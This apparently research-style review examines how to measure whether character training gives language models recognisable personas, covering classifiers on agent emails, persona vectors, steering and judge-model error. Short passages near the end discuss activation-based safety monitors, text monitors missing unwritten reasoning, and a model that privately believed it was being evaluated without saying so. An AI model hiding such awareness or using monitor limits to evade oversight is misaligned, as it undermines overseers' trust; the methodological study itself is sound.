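The replication first scored replies to 300 chat prompts, with no system prompt. The fully trained models reached an F1 of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. These figures are close to those from the original prefill test (0.95, 0.86 and 0.95), but the replication scored ordinary first replies, which should be easier to keep in character. The agreement shows that the classifiers work on chat, but it doesn't confirm the prefill result.

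For the emails, each model received a long system prompt describing its tools and working situation, followed by a task from a user. The model then issued structured commands to the tools and received simulated results until it issued a command to send an email. The classifier received only the body of that email.

| Version of the model | F1 on emails, range over three base models |
|---|---|
| Original | about chance (0.09) |
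| Distillation only | 0.18 to 0.26 |
| Full pipeline | 0.29 to 0.55 |

The fully trained models' scores fell by at least 0.3 in every case, and by much more for some personas than for others. The replication suggests that character training only partly carries over from chat to other settings.

### Why the scores might fall

One possible reason is that the models' character is weaker when they act as agents. Their character training used short exchanges with users and included nothing like a list of tools or a series of commands. They may revert to the behaviour they learned before that training, especially when a long system prompt contains instructions for a job.

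The classifier could also be at fault. It was trained only on chat replies, and an email usually starts with a greeting, so any clue in the opening words disappears even if the character is unchanged. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), a study of detecting machine-written text, reports that word-level clues depend heavily on topic and may not carry over to other kinds of text. It also found that style differs less between kinds of text from the same model than between model families. Sun and colleagues' classifiers transferred well between four collections of prompts, with accuracies from 88% to 99%. This suggests that a change of setting does not necessarily make a classifier fail, but none of those collections contained emails from an agent's task.

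Or the model may be right to hold the persona back, because an email sent for a user is partly in the user's voice. Someone with a sarcastic assistant probably doesn't want it to send sarcastic emails to their landlord. The low score would then describe the email accurately but be poor evidence about the assistant's character.

Results for each persona would help distinguish two explanations. If the models were holding back styles that don't suit an email, sarcasm and poetry should weaken more than the loving persona's warmth, which is welcome in most emails. If the character was weakening in general, there is no obvious reason to expect that difference.

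### Controls that would separate the explanations

Three controls would distinguish these possibilities fairly well:

| If the cause is | A classifier retrained on emails | People who read the emails | Emails requested in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character that weakens in agent work | still scores low | find little of the persona | score much higher |
| A classifier that misreads emails | scores high | recognise the persona | score about as low |
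| A persona held back in users' emails | still scores low | find little of the persona | score about as low |

The classifier should be retrained on emails about some tasks and tested on emails about others, so that it can't rely on the details of a task. A high score would show that the personas leave some trace in emails, but the trace could be as trivial as a favourite way of signing off. Human readers should therefore also rate how gentle or sarcastic each email is, without knowing which model wrote it.

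An easier check on the original classifier would use emails with an obvious persona. Researchers could instruct a strong model to write gentle, sarcastic or poetic emails for the same tasks, have a few readers confirm that the persona is clear, and run the classifier on the emails. If it still scored 0.4, its low scores for the trained models would be very weak evidence about those models' personas.

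A follow-up to the replication partly supplies the third control. It gave the models the same system prompt without the material about tools and asked them to draft the email instead of sending it. Most of the fall in F1 came from the agent setting, and a smaller part came from the email itself. This best fits the explanation that the models' character weakens in agent work, since a user's email should call for the same restraint whether the model drafts it or sends it.

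Comparing the classifier's scores on chat replies and agents' emails doesn't settle whether the persona differs between them. Emails written between tool commands may be shorter and more functional than drafts written in chat, which would give any classifier less evidence of a persona. A draft in chat may also come with a remark to the user, such as an introduction or an offer to revise it. The persona could appear in those remarks, so they would have to be removed before scoring.

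Researchers could also test whether the model is holding back its persona by having the agent write in its own name, for example to tell its user that a task is finished. The agent would then have no need to write in the user's voice. If the persona returned in these messages, the model had probably kept its character and adapted its style when writing emails for the user.

### What carried over from chat to emails

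The full pipeline scored above distillation alone for all three base models, both in the original chat tests and in the emails. In the emails, the original models scored lowest, as expected. So the conclusion that the introspection stage makes personas more recognisable holds in both settings.

The size of the effect differs between chat and emails. The whole pipeline raised F1 from about chance to between 0.29 and 0.55 in emails, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 in chat. For the introspection stage, the comparison depends on how the gain is expressed. The stage raised F1 by an average of 0.16 in the prefill test, and the published ranges imply an average gain between 0.14 and 0.26 in emails, so in absolute terms the effect in emails is about as large or larger. But the stage closed about two thirds of the gap to a perfect score in the prefill test, and only between a fifth and a third in emails.

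A classifier that missed most of the clues in both arms' emails could produce the same pattern, because both scores would move towards chance while their order stayed the same. The order of the arms is therefore more trustworthy than any estimate of how much character persists in agent work.

The order still doesn't explain why the full pipeline does better. An agent's task has a system prompt and many turns, as did the conversations in the introspection stage. Distillation used neither, so the full-pipeline arm may again have benefited from practice with the format. The arm with extra in-character conversations would also be useful for the emails, as long as some of those conversations had system prompts.

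### Forty-seven training runs

Maiya and colleagues trained each model once, so repeated training runs would be valuable. Ledden reports 47 runs with Llama 3.1 8B in *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, nine or ten for each of five new personas, including a curious astrophysicist and an empathetic counsellor. The runs for each persona differ in their random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training.

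This is a loose replication. Ledden put introspection first, then trained on dialogues, half of which had a system prompt, and finished with preference optimisation. The comparison is between the untrained model and the fully trained one. No arm skips introspection, so the 47 runs provide no evidence about what that stage contributes.

Ledden's main score, "character alignment", rose from 0.57 to 0.79. The write-up doesn't explain who or what assigned the score, or what a value of 0.79 means, so it can't be compared with an F1 of 0.79. Another result suggests that the scoring was lenient. The rate of "distillation success", which Ledden describes as staying in character without a system prompt, rose from 64% before training to 84% after. If the untrained model also had no system prompt, it had no information about which character to play, so presumably many of the replies that passed were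 ordinary ones.

The five personas started between 0.51 and 0.64, and all finished between 0.77 and 0.80. Ledden observes that the sarcastic and humorous characters improved most and suggests that nuanced personas benefit most from this training. But the counsellor improved just as much, by 0.26. A simpler explanation is that the personas that started lowest improved most because all five reached about the same final score. That shared score could reflect a limit of the measure, if replies rarely score above 0.8.

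The write-up gives only averages for these outcomes. It reports ranges between seeds for the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, which ended between 0.17 and 0.70 in the first phase. Loss is a poor substitute for the outcomes because two runs with different losses may produce equally convincing characters. Ledden's home page emphasises validation with ten seeds and confidence intervals. It gives p-values for one other project but no p-values for this one.

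The standard deviation of the final score between seeds is missing. If it were 0.05, the difference between two arms with one run each would have a standard deviation of 0.07 from chance alone, so a gain of 0.11 for a single persona could easily be luck. With ten runs per arm, that standard deviation would fall to 0.02. Ledden's 47 trained models would be enough to estimate the variation between seeds for five personas without further training.

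## Persona directions read from a model's activations

A classifier uses only the finished text, so even a greeting can skew its result. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also record its activations while it writes and project them onto a persona vector. This works on ordinary replies, so it doesn't require a questionnaire, which the model might recognise, or a list of trait words for the model to choose from. The projection also gives a continuous score, so it could distinguish between two replies that a judge would rate equally at 80. Whether the score measures the intended trait depends largely on how the researchers found the vector.

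### From contrasting prompts to a score

The standard method comes from work that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. For gentleness, it would have five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts, one describing a gentle character and the other a harsh one.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. Have a judge model score the answers, and discard those that are incoherent or don't show what their prompt asked for.
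4. Average the activations at one layer over each remaining answer, then over all the gentle answers and all the harsh ones.
5. Subtract the harsh average from the gentle average.

The result is the persona vector v. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used such vectors to predict a chatbot's personality from its system prompt. Their score for an activation a is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖.

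The dot product a · v multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. Dividing by ‖v‖, the length of v, removes the effect of that length, so v contributes only its direction. In an ablation, both arms would answer the same messages, and researchers would average s over each arm's replies.

The judge's errors in the step 3 filter can still affect these scores, even though the scoring itself uses no judge. For example, if the judge rates answers on enthusiasm instead of gentleness, the filter discards quiet, gentle answers and keeps gushing ones. The gentle average then moves towards enthusiasm, and every later projection partly measures enthusiasm.

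The filter can remove most pairs of answers. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited evil behaviour from the open model OLMo-3 7B, 72% of pairs passed the filter with descriptions of a character, 28% with stories and 14% with dialogues. They repeated the extraction with a different judge, and the two vectors for each trait had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The choice between these two judges therefore mattered little, although two judges that both scored enthusiasm as gentleness would also produce similar vectors.

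### Changing behaviour and measuring a trait

Researchers usually check a persona vector by steering with it. If adding the vector makes replies gentler, they conclude that it represents gentleness. This shows only the effect of adding the vector. To show that the projection of the model's activations onto the vector measures gentleness, they would need evidence that the projection rises when the model becomes gentler and stays the same when only other things change.

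Sun and Zhang (2026) examined both uses in *Persona Vectors in Games*. They extracted a vector for altruism from Qwen 2.5 7B and had the model play six economic games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered with the vector.

Sun and Zhang measured the projections under five prompts that encouraged altruism, five that encouraged self-interest, and no prompt. The altruistic prompts raised the projections, as expected, but the selfish prompts produced about the same projections as no prompt. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be selfish by default, or that altruism and selfishness may not lie on a single axis. If they lie on different axes, a score of this kind could show when an arm becomes warmer but not when it becomes colder.

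Even a steering check can mislead if a judge rates only how the replies sound. When Sun and Zhang steered the model towards forgiveness in a game where the other player had betrayed it, the judge rated its replies as more forgiving, but the model entrusted the other player with less money. Similarly, Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions built from descriptions of a person changed self-report but not risk-taking. A projection onto one of those directions might measure how the model represents a description of a risk-taker, not its readiness to take risks.

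### Why different vectors can steer alike

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, proved that steering results alone can't single out one direction. Their argument concerns the logits, the raw scores a model assigns to every possible next token. For a small addition αv at one layer, the logits o are approximately

o(v) ≈ o(0) + αJv,

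where J, the Jacobian, records how much each logit changes when each activation changes. Suppose the output ignores some direction n, so that Jn = 0. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

and steering with v + n has the same effect as steering with v. Since n can have any length, infinitely many vectors steer alike.

The proof is about steering, but it has a consequence for measurement. Before any rescaling, the projections differ by an extra term:

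a · (v + n) = a · v + a · n.

The extra term is zero only if the activation has no component along n, which the proof does not guarantee. Two vectors can therefore be interchangeable for steering but give different scores. If activations in the two arms of an ablation differ along n, one vector will show a difference between the arms that the other does not.

A toy model with two activations shows how this could happen. The first is higher when the model writes prose and lower when it writes lists, and only the second affects gentleness. Suppose the gentle prompts also elicit more prose, so the gentle average minus the harsh average is (4, 3). Dividing by the length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.8, 0.6).

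A reply with activation (2, 1) scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Suppose fine-tuning makes the model write prose where it used to write lists, which adds (1, 0) to the activation. The score rises to 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0, although the model is no gentler. A projection onto (0, 1) would have stayed at 1. A steering test would not reveal the problem, because adding (0.8, 0.6) changes gentleness as much as adding (0, 0.6).

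The first activation in this example controls the format, so the output doesn't ignore it. The error can therefore occur without the strict condition in the proof, as long as the activation is irrelevant to the trait. It could easily occur in Open Character Training. In the example about the dying grandfather, the numbered list disappeared after distillation, which might raise the measured gentleness if the vector was extracted without balancing the format. Researchers could avoid this by asking for the same format in the gentle and harsh answers.

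### Tests of the proof in real models

The proof assumes that n has no effect on the output for any prompt, even though J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore tested whether something similar happens in practice. They added random directions perpendicular to the steering vector in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, then used classifiers to score the outputs for five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. With ten random directions per trait, the addition always changed scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average, which researchers conventionally treat as negligible.

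The perpendicular direction did change the logits, though. For formality in Qwen, it moved them by a distance of 41, almost as far as the steering vector (44). Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding a perpendicular direction disturbed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. In Qwen, the ratio of the two distances was 0.67 to 0.73. But geometry alone would produce this result, because adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the total by one length, while replacing the vector moves it by about √2 lengths. The expected ratio is therefore about 0.71 even if the output ignores no direction. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, are better evidence that the output ignores some directions.

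The researchers also compared each steering vector with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the two vectors' effects on the traits differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so unless the researchers chose the signs to match, some of the components should have pushed the trait the wrong way. The effects may have been similar partly because neither vector had much effect.

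The experiments suggest that many directions have little effect on a given trait, which is enough to make projections unreliable if the arms also differ along those directions. They don't show that most directions have no effect on real outputs.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate that Llama's activations vary noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, but their 200 prompts could reveal variation in at most 200. A dimension in which activations never vary, within or between arms, adds the same amount to both arms' scores, so it can't create a difference. The harm comes from dimensions in which activations vary without affecting the trait.

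### Whether projections follow the trait

Karny and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that projections can measure traits. They had a Claude model write system prompts expressing a trait at five levels, with five prompts per level, and projected the activations of Llama 3.2 3B onto the trait's vector. They then calculated R², the share of the variance in the scores that the intended level explains:

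| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the layer that gave the best average in the same kind of regression. More importantly, the activations came from the last token of the system prompt, before the model had written anything. The scores show that the model's activations reflect how much empathy an instruction asks for, but the replies might not be as empathetic as requested. An ablation of character training would normally have no such instruction, so researchers would have to use activations from the replies, as Sun and Zhang did.

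Karny and colleagues also found that shorter prompts produced larger scores than longer prompts with the same meaning, and that scores were stable only when the prompts were complete, properly punctuated sentences. If the same is true of replies, length could bias this measure as it biases judge models, so an ablation should at least compare replies of similar length.

### Directions that change during training

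Researchers who use one vector for every arm assume that training does not change the trait's direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four persona vectors through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, but they could still steer the finished assistant.

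A similarity of 0.3 is far from accidental, since two random directions in several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. But it would be poor agreement between two measures. If both vectors have length 1, then

early vector = 0.3 × final vector + 0.95 × u,

where u is perpendicular to the final vector. A change of one unit along the final vector raises the early vector's score by 0.3, while the same change along u raises it by 0.95. A vector can therefore be good enough for steering and still mostly respond to something else as a measure.

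Character training is much shorter than pretraining, so it should move the directions less. In OLMo-3, vectors from neighbouring checkpoints remained very similar, and most of the change happened early in training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 2 27B before and after its training as an assistant. Given the same texts, the two versions had nearly identical main axes along which characters differ.

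The way researchers elicit a trait may matter more than the stage of training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil using descriptions, stories and dialogues, and the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. Steering with each vector raised the model's average evil score by 10 to 13 points, but the kind of evil differed. The description vector produced more attacks on people who had challenged the character, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism.

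Gentleness probably has facets too, such as soft wording, patience and attention to feelings. If the introspection stage made a model more patient without softening its wording, a vector could show or miss the gain depending on how it was extracted. Using several elicitation methods would show whether the result depends on the method.

### Fixed and re-extracted directions

Researchers can extract one vector, perhaps from the original model, and use it for every arm. This applies the same measure to each arm, but it understates the trait in an arm whose direction for that trait has moved. Extracting a new vector from each arm accounts for the movement, but each vector may also pick up something different.

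Another toy example shows how both methods can fail. Suppose the two arms are equally gentle, with 5 units each. The distillation-only arm represents gentleness along (0, 1) and the full-pipeline arm along (0.6, 0.8). Both activations also include (2, 0), which is unrelated to gentleness.

| | Distillation only | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| True gentleness | 5 | 5 |
| Activation | (2, 5) | (5, 4) |
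| Score with the fixed direction (0, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Score with each arm's own direction | 5 | 6.2 |

The introspection stage does not change how gentle the model is, although it seems to make the model less gentle when measured with the fixed direction and gentler when measured with re-extracted directions.

The (2, 0) would cancel out if researchers placed each arm's ordinary replies on a scale between that arm's own harsh and gentle averages. But the ends of the scale may also move. A model trained to be loving may give milder replies even when prompted to be harsh, which would bring its harsh average closer to its gentle one and shorten its scale.

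Reluctance could also leave too few harsh answers to extract a vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports this problem with gpt-oss-20b, which refused to produce evil answers. The researchers instead extracted the vector from a publicly available version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral. When they used it to steer the original, the average evil score reached 62 out of 100. A vector from one fine-tuned model can therefore steer a related one, so an arm could use a vector from another arm where extraction works, although the two models' projections may not be on the same scale.

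A better check would separate the text from the model that processes it. Sun and Zhang recorded activations by running finished replies back through the model, and researchers could do the same across arms. Running both arms' replies through the original model with a fixed vector would isolate score differences caused by the replies, and running identical replies through both arms would isolate those caused by the weights. A difference in the second test could be a change in disposition or a shift like the ones in the toy example, so an apparent gain that appears only there needs support from another measure.

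### Traits the model already shows

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* used steering to classify its 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classes a trait as natural if the judge's score was at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. A trait is steerable if its score started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. Most of the rest are intractable.

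| Group of traits | Natural in Qwen3 8B | Natural in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's work (9 traits, such as resourceful) | 9 | 9 |
| Teaching young children (8 traits, such as patient) | 6 | 7 |
| Clinician (17 traits, such as empathy) | 6 | 6 |
| General (19 traits, such as sarcastic) | 3 | 7 |

The natural traits in both models include empathy, patience, gentleness and trustworthiness, which make up much of what the loving constitution is meant to instil. The traits that steering raised most were exaggerated or undesirable, such as hyperbole and sycophancy.

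Part of this pattern comes from the scale, since a trait that starts at 90 can't rise by more than 10 points. The projection has no maximum, so it might still register a gentle model becoming gentler when the judge's score can't rise any further. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* doesn't test this, and it has no random-vector control to show how much of a rise is specific to the trait. *PERSONA* found a similar limit on a Big Five questionnaire, where the model's conscientiousness score levelled off as the researchers strengthened a "dependable" vector. They suspect that the model's developers had already optimised it for reliability.

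Extraction is also harder for a trait the model shows by default. If a model is already gentle, a prompt to be gentle changes little, and most of the difference between the two averages comes from the harsh answers. The vector then mainly separates ordinary politeness from harshness. It may do little to separate ordinary politeness from the deeper affection in the loving constitution, which is the difference that matters in the ablation. Contrasting loving answers with the model's ordinary ones would capture that difference better.

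### The Assistant Axis as a measure of character training

Traits that a model shows by default may also share one broad direction, which would make them hard to tell apart. Lu and colleagues had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role. These averages differed most along a direction running from fantastical characters to roles much like an ordinary assistant, and this direction was very similar in all three models. They defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation when acting normally minus its average over the roles it fully adopted. A high projection onto this axis means the model is acting close to its usual manner.

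This projection partly predicts how often a model gives harmful answers. Lu and colleagues gave the models 2,750 opening turns with various role prompts, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. A lower projection in the first turn was associated with more harmful answers in the second. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude, so the projection explained 15% to 27% of the variance. The projection does not show which character the model has adopted. Angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

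Lu and colleagues propose tracking how training data moves a model along such axes, particularly data meant to shape its character. Their results suggest this would work better for some personas than others. The traits least like the models' normal activations included poetic in Gemma, impulsive and nonchalant in Qwen, and sarcastic in Llama. All four are personas in Open Character Training, and training a model on one of them would probably lower the model's projection onto the axis. Patient and supportive were among the traits closest to Llama's normal activations, so training Llama to be more loving might hardly move it along the axis.

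The user's message also explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, and models drifted furthest from their usual manner in conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness. Researchers should therefore give both arms identical user messages. If a simulated user responds freely, the model in the more loving arm may draw out more painful disclosures, and its projection could fall because of them.

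The axis assumes that a single direction represents the assistant, an assumption Lu and colleagues call "likely flawed". Some of the assistant's character may be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations, and no projection could detect a change in that part.

### How far developers rely on activations

Developers increasingly want to read activations because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the text may miss problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team turned towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. Some of Anthropic's monitors already use tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

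That judgment is about detecting dangerous behaviour, where one miss can be serious. An ablation can tolerate more random error, but a projection is a single number that does not show why it changed.

The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) might help with this. It trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. If one arm of an ablation had a higher gentleness score, researchers could compare descriptions for replies from both arms. The score would be supported if the descriptions differed mainly in what they said about the user's feelings. Differences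 mainly in what they said about the replies' length or layout would suggest that the vector had picked up the format.

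## How measurement error hides real effects and creates false ones

A persona vector can pick up formatting, a judge model can reward length, and a classifier can rely on catchphrases. Such errors usually make a real difference look smaller when they are the same in both arms of an ablation, but they can produce a false difference when they vary between arms. An invented ablation shows how large both problems can be.

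### Equal errors in both arms

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model trained with the full pipeline is gentle in 60% of its answers, and a model trained without the introspection stage is gentle in 50%. A judge labels each answer "gentle" or "not gentle" and is right 80% of the time on both kinds. It therefore labels 80% of the gentle answers and 20% of the others as gentle:

- Full pipeline: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%
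- Reduced pipeline: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 50%

The true difference is 10 points, but the judge reports 6. In general,

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of gentle answers that the judge labels gentle, and specificity is the share of the other answers that it labels not gentle. Statisticians call the factor in brackets Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.6 here.

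The number of answers needed grows roughly with 1/J². To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a researcher with perfect labels would need about 385 answers per arm. With this judge, the researcher would need about 1,080, or 2.8 times as many. A judge that is right 70% of the time would require more than six times as many answers as perfect labels would.

A researcher who overlooked this might collect 400 answers per arm. That gives an 82% chance of detecting the difference with perfect labels but only a 40% chance with the judge, so the researcher would probably miss the difference and might drop a useful stage of training. Knowing J doesn't restore the lost information, because dividing by 0.6 turns the 6 points back into 10 but also widens the 95% interval from ±6.9 points to ±11.5.

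A judge can lose most of its ability to tell answers apart without any obvious sign. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three judge models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Mistral-Small gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. An ablation scored by such a judge would show almost no difference between any two arms.

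Researchers can catch this with a small set of answers whose quality they already know. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, the score gap between sound and flawed proposals fell from 0.73 standard deviations with the older Mistral-Small to 0.24 with the newer version. They estimate that about 200 judge calls are enough to diagnose the problem. The check has to use the same prompt and kind of text as the ablation, because the problem eased when they reworded the prompt and did not occur on code reviews.

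### Errors that differ between the arms

Now suppose both arms are gentle in exactly 50% of their answers, but the full-pipeline arm writes longer ones. The judge mistakes some of the extra length for care, so it labels 30% of this arm's answers that aren't gentle as gentle, instead of 20%. The full-pipeline arm scores 0.8 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 55%, while the reduced arm still scores 50%.

When both arms have the same true share of gentle answers, θ, the false difference is

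θ × (difference in sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (difference in false-positive rate).

In this example, that is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10, or 5 points. Collecting more answers only makes the false effect look more certain:

| Answers per arm | Typical 95% interval for the difference | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1.9 to 11.9 points | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 to 9.4 points | 61% |
| 4,000 | 2.8 to 7.2 points | 99% |

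Unequal errors can also reverse a real effect. If the full-pipeline arm were gentle in 45% of its answers, the judge would score it at 52.5%, still above the other arm's 50%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a case in which a judge reversed the true result. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. The answer key showed that Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but marking by one of the judges, Mistral Large, made Gemma appear 12.7 points less accurate, with an interval from −17.3 to −7.9. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

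Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, estimated how often imperfect labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

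The 31% partly reflects borderline cases. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the significance threshold, so a change in p from .04 to .06 would count. Near the threshold, error rates approached 70%. But an ablation comparing two versions of one recipe may well be borderline too.

### Noise in continuous scores

Random error affects ratings from 0 to 100, or projections onto a persona vector, somewhat differently. If one arm is truly 5 points gentler, noisy ratings will still put it 5 points ahead on average. But the noise spreads out the scores within each arm, which shrinks the standardised effect, the difference divided by the standard deviation within an arm:

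observed standardised effect = true standardised effect × √reliability.

Suppose the true scores within an arm have a variance of 100 and measurement error adds another 100. The relevant reliability, that of answers within one arm, is then 0.5, and the standard deviation of the measured scores rises from 10 to 14.1. A 5-point difference between arms shrinks from 0.5 standard deviations to 0.35, and the number of answers needed to detect it doubles from about 63 per arm to 126.

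Rating each answer several times helps if the errors are independent. Averaging four such ratings would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. But Yang and colleagues found that repeated ratings from one judge mostly repeat its errors, so the same budget is usually better spent on answers to new prompts.

Attenuation, the shrinking of an effect or correlation by noise, can also make two measures look more different than they are. In Contreras's data, judge models' verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with reply word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Contreras treats this as an example of judges relying on length. But the human ratings had a reliability of only .31, and correcting for that raises their correlation with word count to .79 (.44/√.31). Judges may still give length too much weight, but noise in the human ratings could explain much of the gap.

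### The largest of 144 changes

An ablation that measures many outcomes will show some apparent changes even if training changed nothing. Open Character Training scores 144 traits, and with a Bradley–Terry fit, a change in one of those scores has a random error of about 26 Elo points.

Even if no trait had changed, the largest of the 144 measured gains would average about 70 points, because the largest of 144 random draws from a bell curve is typically 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The five largest gains would range from about 50 to 70 points, and the five largest losses would be similar in size. A chart of those ten traits would appear to show a change in character. With simple Elo updating at K = 32, which is noisier, the largest false gain would be nearly 200 points.

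Maiya and colleagues chart the largest changes this way. Their comparison of the original and fully trained models is less vulnerable to measurement error because training spread the scores widely. The same chart comparing distillation with the full pipeline would be riskier because the real changes are probably smaller.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 144 traits, a change would have to exceed about 95 points instead of 52 to count as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported changes. Zhang and Yang applied it to eleven outcomes, and one judge's apparent shift towards strictness, with p ≈ .045, was no longer significant. Both methods assume that each p-value is correct, so neither protects against a biased judge.

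Testing fewer outcomes preserves more statistical power. For the loving persona, a researcher could choose eight words such as "gentle" and eight opposites such as "blunt" before training, then subtract the average score of the opposites from the average score of the first eight. The change in this index would have a random error of about 13 points, so a change of 26 points would be significant.

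The index can miss a change nobody expected. Researchers can still look for such changes if they retest any they find with new contests before reporting them. Retesting also corrects the exaggeration that comes from picking large changes. If true changes have a standard deviation of 30 points and the error is 26, a trait with a measured gain of 100 points has really gained about 56 on average.

The judge and prompt also have to be fixed in advance. Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among their models and a few paraphrased prompts. As a practical compromise, *A Unified Per-Token Gating Family for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) searched broadly with one training run per setting, then fixed nine comparisons and retrained both sides of each with three seeds.

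### Revising the constitution on the test

Maiya and colleagues refined their constitutions after testing early models, and suggest using the trait choice test to guide wording changes. This is a sensible way to develop a constitution, but once a test has guided the revisions, its score for the result is biased.

If a researcher trained models on ten equally good versions of the loving constitution and kept the one with the highest score for "gentle", random error in the contests alone would put the winner about 29 points above the average version. A new set of contests would remove this advantage.

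Repeated revisions may raise scores in ways specific to the test. They may favour wording that the judge happens to reward, or teach the model to pick the word "gentle" from a list without writing more gently. The final evaluation should therefore use trait words and user requests that played no part in the revisions, and preferably a different judge. Researchers must set this material aside early and not use it before the final evaluation.

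Comparing distillation with the full pipeline is safer than comparing either with the original model, because both arms use the revised constitution. But if only the full-pipeline results guided the revisions, the wording may suit that arm better.

### Training runs as the unit of replication

A thousand answers from one trained model give a good estimate of how that model behaves. But researchers usually run an ablation to learn about the training recipe, and the same recipe produces a somewhat different model each time because the random seed affects the order of the data and the starting values of any added weights. The same seed affects every answer from a run, so together those answers count as only one observation of the recipe.

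With k training runs per arm and n answers per run, the variance of the difference between two arms is

2 × (σ²_run/k + σ²_answer/(k × n)).

Here σ_run is the standard deviation between runs, and σ_answer is the standard deviation between answers from one run. More answers reduce only the second term.

Suppose the share of gentle answers varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a researcher compares two runs of the same recipe. With 1,000 answers from each run, an analysis that ignores training variation gives a standard error of 2.2 points, but the true standard error is 6.1. The chance of a falsely significant difference is 47% instead of 5%. With 10,000 answers per run, that chance rises to 81%.

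A standard deviation of 4 points is plausible for some behaviours. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two small models with five seeds per dataset and measured how often each run complied with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% across five runs of Llama 3.2 1B. That range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points, although randomness in the replies may account for some of it.

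*ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a Turkish chat model with 151 million parameters, shows larger variation among three runs trained on identical data with different seeds. The runs failed the 50-trial version of an identity test 3, 9 and 18 times, a standard deviation of 7.5. If all three had the same underlying failure rate, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 3.

Such a small model may be unusually unstable, but *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a similar problem in a 35-billion-parameter model. The share of replies without the requested answer line varied from 3% to 41% across three seeds. Yet the model reasoned in the intended language in every run, and the average length of its reasoning hardly changed, so one stable outcome is weak evidence that others are stable.

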